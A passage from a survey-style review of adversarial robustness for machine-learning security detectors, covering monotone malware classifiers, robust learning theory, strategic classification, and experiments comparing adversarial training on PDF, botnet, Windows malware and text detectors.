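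Gimenez and colleagues argue that every robust detector is monotone once the features are processed suitably. The detector's verdict can itself serve as the single feature, with 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious, because permitted changes to a robust detector's input can move the verdict from 0 to 1 but not back. Their proof uses scores instead and requires that permitted changes never lower the score, which is slightly stronger than requiring that they never remove an alarm. Monotonicity therefore doesn't exclude any robust detector, but the result gives no method for finding an accurate one.

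### The price in accuracy

Incer and colleagues compared their monotone detector with an ordinary one on about 1.1 million programs, training on older scans and testing on newer ones. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and the monotone one caught 61.9%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security", but it reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the loss of features, since the monotone detector had only half of them.

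They recovered most of it by running both detectors and raising an alarm if either did. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. The monotone detector caught 56%, which the attacker can't disguise with the changes it covers. The ordinary detector caught another 17%, which he can disguise with those changes. This seems a sensible compromise, since the defender gives up little against attackers who don't adapt.

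Gimenez and colleagues found that making a classifier monotone does not help if it uses the wrong features. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files per detector. With the standard EMBER features, monotone boosted trees resisted all eight attacks on only 73.5% of the files, slightly fewer than ordinary boosted trees did. EMBER includes the proportions of different bytes in a file, and adding bytes of one kind lowers the proportions of the others.

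With 40 hand-picked features, the monotone trees resisted every attack, but their AUC (the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one) was only 76.2%. Ordinary trees with the same features had an AUC of 92.3% and resisted 99% of attacks. Most of the resistance in this test therefore came from the features, and the monotone constraint lowered AUC by 16 points while stopping only the last 1% of attacks. That looks like a bad trade, although the attacks came from standard tools with a one-minute limit, and an attacker who studied the ordinary trees might evade them more often.

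A detector can also learn which combinations of features are safe. If an attacker replaces one file-opening call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one. Neither count is safe, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT, also from Gimenez and colleagues, learns such sums from examples of altered malware and feeds them to a monotone network. Suppose each change shifts the features by one of a finite number of vectors. If training ensures that none of these vectors lowers a learned sum, then no series of changes can lower one either.

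In the experiment, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96% of the files. The guarantee requires knowledge of every possible shift, but Gimenez and colleagues trained ERDALT on 1,033 altered examples. They describe it as empirically robust, not certified.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces the loss by making only part of an Android malware detector monotone. The detector, MalSets, represents an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests, and uses a neural network to turn each string into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps the largest number produced by any string, then adds up the results with weights that are never negative.

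Suppose there are two positions, with weights 2 and 1. A malicious app has two strings, which give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The largest values in each position are 0.9 and 0.3, so the score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1. If the attacker adds a harmless string that gives (0.1, 0.6), the largest values become 0.9 and 0.6 and the score rises to 2.4. Adding strings can't lower either maximum, however the network computes the numbers, so the defender can use a network of any complexity.

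Herzog and colleagues tested this on about 225,000 apps from Google Play. An attacker who knew the model could copy up to 100 pieces of harmless code into the malware. With these additions, none of the malware that MalSets had detected evaded it, compared with 96.5% for the same design without the restriction on the final weights. The table includes their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The measures in different rows aren't comparable.

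| Study and method | Measure | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, boosted trees | malware caught at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, boosted trees with 40 features | AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues, boosted trees | F1 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Herzog and colleagues, MalSets | F1 | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The guarantee lowers MalSets' F1 by about a fifth and that of the boosted trees by more than a third. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many attackers adapt. Herzog and colleagues also let the attacker disguise all malware, with analysts labelling 400 apps a month for retraining. The unrestricted version then scored 36.7, or 30.3 when the attacker also avoided being selected for labelling, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. The guarantee lowered F1 by about 10 points when nobody attacked and raised it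 by 2 to 8 points when everybody did.

It also covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or obscure features, but leave those attacks out of scope. Microsoft describes the same limit, explaining that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model.

### Learning against any set of changes

Monotone detectors rely on changes that all push features in one direction. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) drops even this requirement. It lets the attacker turn x into any input in an arbitrary nonempty set U(x), such as a ball in some metric or the set of all files with the same function as x.

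They measure a detector h by its robust risk, the probability that a random example x with true label y has at least one version in U(x) that h labels wrongly:

R(h) = P( h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) )

A defender wants to use a finite number of examples to find a detector with nearly the lowest robust risk in a family. Whether this is possible depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its detectors can label in every possible combination. Detectors that flag everything above some threshold on one feature have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or pass any single input but can't flag the lower of two inputs while passing the higher.

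Montasser and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is enough for any U. The learner sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, and it may have to return a detector from outside the family, which is called improper learning.

A toy version of their construction, with 300 attacks that each have many disguises, shows why. Every detector in the family misses one disguise for each of 100 attacks and flags everything else, and no two detectors miss the same disguise. Only 200 of the attacks occur in practice, and the disguises that one detector misses all belong to the other 100.

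Suppose the defender sees 100 of the 200 attacks that occur. He can pick a detector with no gaps among those 100, but its 100 gaps must then lie among the other 200 possible attacks, and he can't tell which half of those occur. On average, 50 of the 200 attacks that occur will have a disguise that works. A majority vote of any three detectors in the family has no gaps, because no two of them miss the same disguise.

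The proof uses ordinary balls around each attack rather than strange sets of changes, so even a correct metric wouldn't remove this difficulty for a defender who insists on staying within the family.

The theorem applies to an attacker with no natural metric because it doesn't require costs, symmetry or the triangle inequality. But the learner needs U(x), the list of possible changes, which researchers find hard to complete. The theorem also guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best detector in the family. In the toy program where padding makes an attack identical to a normal run, no detector that uses only call names has a low robust risk, so nearly matching the best of them achieves little.

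The theorem does make it easier to include doubtful changes. If each input has at most k possible versions, the number of examples needed grows only roughly with the logarithm of k, so going from a thousand versions to a million doubles the logarithmic factor. But a longer list of versions may raise the lowest achievable risk if it makes more attacks look like harmless inputs.

### When the defender doesn't know the costs or the changes

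*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies whether a learner can become robust without an explicit description of the perturbation set U, given some reasonable form of access to it. A security tester who tries to evade the detector could provide such access.

The halving algorithm, a standard method from online learning, can limit how many mistakes a defender makes. The defender starts with 1,000 candidate detectors, at least one of which labels every harmless input and every version of every attack correctly, and he classifies each input by their majority vote. When the tester finds a disguise that the vote passes, he discards every candidate that passed it. When the vote flags a harmless input, he discards every candidate that flagged it. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, but a detector that is always correct is never discarded.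 The vote can make at most nine mistakes, because ten halvings would leave less than one candidate.

The defender never needs a distance or a list of changes. But the tester has to be able to find whatever a real attacker would find, and it is a strong assumption that one of the 1,000 candidate detectors is perfect. If a new action defeats all of them, the bound no longer applies.

Strategic classification deals with a related problem, in which people change their own records to get a favourable decision. Suppose a bank approves loans to applicants with a score of at least t. Applicants who would repay have a true score of 6, and those who wouldn't have a true score of 4. Everyone can raise his score by up to s points at a cost below the value of the loan. To approve only the right people, the bank needs

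4 + s < t ≤ 6 + s

If s is 3, a threshold of 8 classifies every applicant correctly. If raising the score is harder than the bank thinks and s is 1.5, the good applicants reach only 7.5 and the bank rejects everyone. If it is easier and s is 4.5, the bad applicants reach 8.5 and the bank approves everyone. If the bank misjudges this difficulty, a rule that looks perfect can get an entire group wrong.

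Now suppose the bank knows only that s lies between 2.5 and 3.5. Any threshold above 7.5 and up to 8.5 works for every value in that range, even if s differs between applicants. In general, a safe threshold exists if the range of s is narrower than 2, the gap between the two groups. If s can be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, every threshold fails for some value of s.

Defending against evasion is easier in one respect, because harmless users usually don't disguise themselves. If only the bad applicants change their scores, a threshold of 6 works whenever s is below 2, and the bank needs no lower limit on s. The defender then needs only a lower bound on the attacker's cost, as in Kireev and colleagues' work on prices. If good applicants also have to change their records to be accepted, overestimating the attacker's abilities can be as damaging as underestimating them.

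### Costs that move a whole distribution

In another branch of the theory, the attacker can alter the whole distribution of inputs but incurs a transport cost, which is the lowest average cost of turning the original inputs into the altered ones. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses such costs to compute a limit that no classifier can beat.

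Suppose half of all inputs are one identical attack, half are one identical harmless input, and the attacker can turn the first into the second. A missed attack or a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and the disguise costs c, between 0 and 1, in the same units. Even if the defender may choose his verdicts at random, the best he can guarantee is an average loss, minus what the attacker pays, of

(1 − c) / 2

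With a free disguise this is 0.5, no better than guessing. With c = 0.2 it is 0.4.

The individual cost c(x, x′) doesn't have to be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality, and it can be infinite. But the theory still needs a distance between inputs to define which inputs are close together and which regions are bounded. Leaving an input unchanged must have zero cost, and the cost can't jump upward at the limit of a series of changes. Roughly, the attacker also can't bring inputs from arbitrarily far away into a bounded region at a bounded cost, unless the cost is a capped version of one that satisfies this rule.

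These conditions allow some free changes. If features are non-negative counts, assigning zero cost to additions and infinite cost to all other changes satisfies the conditions, because an input can only have come from one whose counts are no larger. Unlimited free deletion violates the condition on distant inputs, because the attacker could reduce files of any size to the same small file.

Statistical results need more regularity. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) use the smoothness of the cost to prove how the loss computed from a sample varies around its average. To show that their key quantities are unique for two classes, they assume that each class has a continuous density on a connected region. Counts of packets or system calls don't satisfy this assumption because they take only whole values. This theory doesn't require the cost to be a metric,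 but most of its stronger results suit smooth numerical features better than program files or call sequences.

### What does a certificate still offer?

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate holds against every attack method within its region, but they doubt that this amounts to security. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label with 75% of the votes, so every input receives a certificate even though the classifier provides no protection.

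In a test, researchers know which files are malicious, so they can rule out the useless classifier by counting how many of those files the detector both flags and certifies. A defender who receives an unknown file can't make that check, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives him no information about whether someone has altered the file. They regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable information he can act on.

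This goes a little too far. Suppose a detector labels a file harmless and certifies that label for 100 edits. The detector must then label every file within 100 edits harmless too, so an attacker who made this file from one the detector would have flagged must have used more than 100 edits. The certificate therefore rules out lightly edited versions of attacks the detector can recognise, but not attacks it would have missed anyway. The useless classifier's certificates rule out nothing, because it never flags a file.

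A monotone detector gives similar information without counting edits. If it labels a file harmless, nobody can have made that file by adding permitted content to a file the detector flags. An edit certificate does not rule this out when an attacker can add padding without effort.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a radius is hard to interpret on its own. A radius of 2 around an example might enclose every example in one dataset and no other example in another. The defender can convert a radius r into money or effort using the rule that evasion costs more than a · r, but only with a positive lower bound a on the cost per unit of distance.

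They consider the objection that even a limited guarantee improves security. They reply that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences, so that certificates become "security theater". This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies could use as advertising. Better labelling could address this problem without giving up the proofs.

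Cullen and colleagues want certificates to cover more kinds of change, including edits to sequences. Several certificates help, but an attacker can combine changes that are covered only by separate certificates. If one certificate covers up to 100 byte edits and another covers only additions, but any number of them, a file with a million added bytes and one replaced byte lies outside both.

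## Does training against a convenient distance protect against real attacks?

A distance can be a poor measure of the attacker's cost and still be useful for training. To harden a detector, a defender needs to train it on many disguised attacks, and feature vectors are much quicker to produce than working files. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that disguising the feature vector of a Windows program took 0.002 seconds, while disguising the program itself took 45 seconds. Producing 100,000 examples would therefore take about three minutes with feature vectors and 52 days with real programs.

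To test this shortcut, researchers harden two copies of the same detector. They train one on feature vectors from an attack that takes little compute and usually limits or penalises the distance from the base attack. They train the other on disguised objects that still work. Then they attack both copies with a method that produces working objects and compare robust accuracy, the share of disguised attacks each copy still catches.

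### Training against any attack procedure

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, give a training method that needs no cost formula. It uses a procedure O, which takes a detector and an attack and returns a disguised version of the attack. O can minimise a distance, search through working files or imitate what people have done. The method has four steps:

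1. Train a detector on the original data.
2. Run O on every malicious example.
3. Add any new disguises to the training data, label them malicious, and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until O finds nothing new.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. The proof also gives a bound for the final detector h:

loss of h after O has disguised the attacks ≤ loss of h on the enlarged training data

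The bound holds because the method stops only when the training data already contains every disguise that O finds against h. Suppose there are 100 original attacks, and h misses a total of 3 attacks and disguises in the enlarged data. Then at most 3 of the 100 attacks can evade h through O.

The bound does not cover attacks outside the training data, or an attacker who finds better disguises than O does. Finding the best disguise is often NP-hard, so in practice O only approximates it. Li and colleagues add a correction for a search that sometimes misses the best disguise, but the result still assumes that the attacker's cost function is the one in Li and colleagues' model. The bound also fails if the defender removes or reweights the added examples to restore the original balance between attacks and harmless inputs.

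They also tested retraining when the defender gets the attacker's cost wrong. Retraining still worked when the defender assumed an exponential cost and the attacker's was quadratic, but both costs rise with the Euclidean distance from the base attack, so they rank any two disguises in the same order. In a more demanding test, the attacker's cost accounted for equivalent features and the defender's did not. Retraining helped there too, though neither test covers an attacker who can add unlimited content at no cost.

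O can also be a model of observed human behaviour. Li and colleagues used one based on an earlier experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The retrained filter caught more of the emails that the participants had altered. The participants were much less effective than the automated attacks, so a defender who trains only against optimised attacks may be preparing for a stronger opponent than most spammers.

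### Four PDF detectors

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues used a version of this method to compare the two kinds of training on PDF malware. Two of their detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, examine a file's structure. Each feature records whether the file contains a particular path through its tree of objects, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. The third, PDFRate, examines content and metadata, such as the file's size and how often certain keywords occur. Tong and colleagues tested it with numerical features (PDFRate-R) and with the same features reduced to zero or non-zero (PDFRate-B).

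The working attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF and keeps the most promising versions. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to check that they still behave maliciously. The cheap attack changed one feature at a time to reduce

f(x) + λ · Σ (x_i − x^A_i)²

where f is the detector's score, higher for files that look more malicious, and λ sets how strongly the attacker wants to stay close to the base attack.

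The training data contained about 10,000 files from the Contagio archive. The table shows how many of 100 other malicious files each detector still caught when EvadeML tried to disguise them. The last column gives the results for a repair described below.

| Detector | Features | No hardening | Trained on feature vectors | Trained on EvadeML | Feature vectors, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
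| SL2013 | 6,087 paths | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost | 961 merged paths | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 135 numbers | 2 | 100 | 96 | not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | 135 yes-or-no values | 100 | 100 | not needed | 100 |

For the structural detectors, training on feature vectors helped a lot but left 30 to 38 files that EvadeML could disguise. For PDFRate-R, the same method did at least as well as training on EvadeML itself. The experiment can't show why the results differ, because the structural detectors differ from PDFRate in the number, type and meaning of their features. But recording only whether each of PDFRate's features was zero or non-zero protected it as well as any training did, which surprised the researchers. Gimenez and colleagues likewise found that the choice of features can matter more than how the defender constrains the classifier.

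Training on feature vectors also made the detectors less accurate on undisguised files. Their AUC stayed at about 99% or higher, but they missed noticeably more malware when the defender allowed very few false alarms.

### Features the attack can't drop

The feature-space attack has the same fault as edit distance in the toy intrusion, where deleting C was the easiest way past the detector. The formula counts removing the feature for a malicious script as a single change and adds no penalty for losing the script. Retraining then labels the resulting vector malicious, although a file with that vector might be harmless. This probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

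Tong and colleagues fix training against a convenient distance by using conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. To find them, they delete each object in turn from a malicious PDF and run the file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stops, they restore the object, replace it with one from a harmless file, and rerun the file. The corresponding feature counts as conserved for that file if both changes stop the malicious behaviour. They then combine the results from many files and drop a feature if the files where it wasn't conserved outnumber those where it was by at least three to one.

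This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. The feature-space attack is otherwise unchanged, but it can no longer alter these features. In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, they now have infinite weight, but they were chosen by testing real files rather than by an expert's guess.

The repair raised SL2013's result from 62 to 87 files and Hidost's from 70 to 100, and recovered much of the lost accuracy. Ordinary statistics would not have found the right features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the eight features that best separate malicious from harmless files, only three were conserved. A malicious file may need a list of pages, for example, but harmless files have one too, so its presence does not help separate them.

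An expert might protect the features that involve JavaScript. That worked even better for SL2013, which then caught all 100 files, but Hidost caught only 53. The method's success depends on which features the defender protects, and Tong and colleagues leave open how much small differences in the list matter. They define conserved features only for yes-or-no values, so the repair doesn't directly apply to packet sizes or delays.

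### Training on one working attack

Most of the detectors hardened against EvadeML did badly when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. Training on EvadeML looks like the safer choice in the table for a defender with the resources to do it, but the table shows how those detectors did against the attack they trained on.

MalGAN uses a neural network to choose which features to add. In most cases, every file it altered evaded the detectors trained on EvadeML. The detectors that had the repair and were trained on feature vectors caught every file. Another attack exploited a bug in how PDFRate reads files. PDFRate-R caught only 30% of the altered files after training on EvadeML, but 100% after training on feature vectors. PDFRate-B with the repair caught 98%, even though this attack hides the conserved features.

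The feature-space attack can change any feature, whereas EvadeML produces only the kinds of disguise its search finds. A detector trained on EvadeML can therefore learn to recognise those disguises in particular. This is the best evidence that a wrong distance can be useful in training, although MalGAN is a favourable test because it also works on feature vectors. Tong and colleagues treat the MalGAN results as realistic because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a file.

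A fourth kind of attack, which puts malicious code into a harmless PDF, still got some files past the repaired structural detectors. It placed scripts on unusual paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, and training can't make a detector use information missing from its features.

### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in three domains. For text, the unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, replaces characters, so "poorly" may become "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, substitutes words of similar meaning. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87% of the altered texts with which DeepWordBug fooled the model, compared with 7% for TextFooler. The text results therefore concern unrealistic attacks in general rather than norms.

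For botnet traffic and Windows malware, the low-compute attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly changes all features in the direction that most increases the detector's error. The working attack on botnet detectors was FENCE, which changes related traffic features together so that the result obeys the constraints between them. The working attack on malware detectors was AIMED, which alters program files and checks in a sandbox that they still run. The table gives robust accuracy against FENCE and AIMED.

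| Data | No hardening | Trained on the cheap attack | Trained on the working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News topics | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnets, a little for text and practically none for malware. Neither training for four times as long on misspelled text nor raising the number of disguised malware vectors from 1,500 to 6,000 improved the results. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will, but a fourfold increase is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

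They explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the two attacks in each domain move an input. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For botnets it averaged between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from a port that botnets often use. For malware it was only 0.39, or an angle of about 67 degrees.

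The size of the changes differed even more. AIMED moved a malicious program an average of 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless one, while PGD moved it only 0.02 times that distance. PGD's examples stay close to the original file, so training on them never exposes the detector to the large changes that AIMED makes.

Direction and size can't be the whole explanation, since the two text attacks were similar in both and training on the convenient one still gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the synonym attack reaching a wider range of sentences. Satisfying the known constraints wasn't enough either. A third attack on malware produced only vectors that satisfied them, but it mainly changed the byte frequencies, and training on it left robust accuracy at 76%.

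The botnet result gives limited reassurance about real attacks. FENCE works on feature vectors and keeps its changes within a maximum ℓ2 distance, so the test excludes attackers who can make large changes with no extra effort. The study also measures ordinary performance by AUC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so the hardened detectors could have reached 100% partly by flagging more traffic of every kind. For Rbot, the original detector's AUC was only 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, so protecting it doesn't achieve much.

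Adversarial training more generally can also give little protection. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and colleagues (2020) reproduced 41 phishing URL detectors and found that adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by only 6% on average.

### What do attackers do in practice?

All these experiments use attacks that researchers designed. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for evidence of what attackers do outside the laboratory. They found no incidents that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs optimised to fool a model).

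The researchers then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

Their description of Facebook's spam detection also raises doubts about the query theorems. The system combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the system doesn't return its decision immediately. An attacker sending thousands of queries would have to get past the first layers, and might not learn which message caused which response.

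CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which participants had to alter phishing pages to evade a detector without changing how the pages looked in a browser. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Measuring effort in queries would therefore rank these two teams in the opposite order from measuring it in days, although a late submission doesn't prove that a team worked longer.

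Researchers rarely measure the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human work involved.

This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are absent. The 9,000 samples include only pages the detector was uncertain about, so any page it confidently classified as harmless would be missing. We also can't tell from a finished page how its author found the disguise, since trial and error and a gradient method could produce the same change. Incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported. The detailed cases concern phishing and spam, so they provide little evidence about intruders. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether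 real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A later paper that Apruzzese co-wrote, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), cites the same pages as evidence that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. It describes all 9,000 as having evaded the detector, although the 2023 study reported only that the detector was uncertain about them. The two papers differ partly in terminology, since Yuan and colleagues accept that these tactics may differ from the optimised changes that researchers study in images.

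Attackers' habits also depend on the defences they face. If an old trick still works, a phisher has no reason to put money or effort into a better one, so his current behaviour doesn't reveal what he would do against a hardened detector.

More recent papers still disagree about what this means for defenders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point that nobody has shown a real intruder using gradients, and argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks achieve too little in intrusion detection to justify their drawbacks. It considers the most practical attacks to be blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

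*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who doesn't compute gradients but tries random changes and keeps the best. Such attackers can still search for weaknesses if they can see how the detector responds. EvadeML, for example, finds evasive PDFs without gradients, and training on feature vectors still made three of the four PDF detectors much harder for it to evade. To decide whether this training is worthwhile, a defender therefore needs to know whether the training examples resemble the changes that attackers can easily make, not just whether attackers compute gradients.
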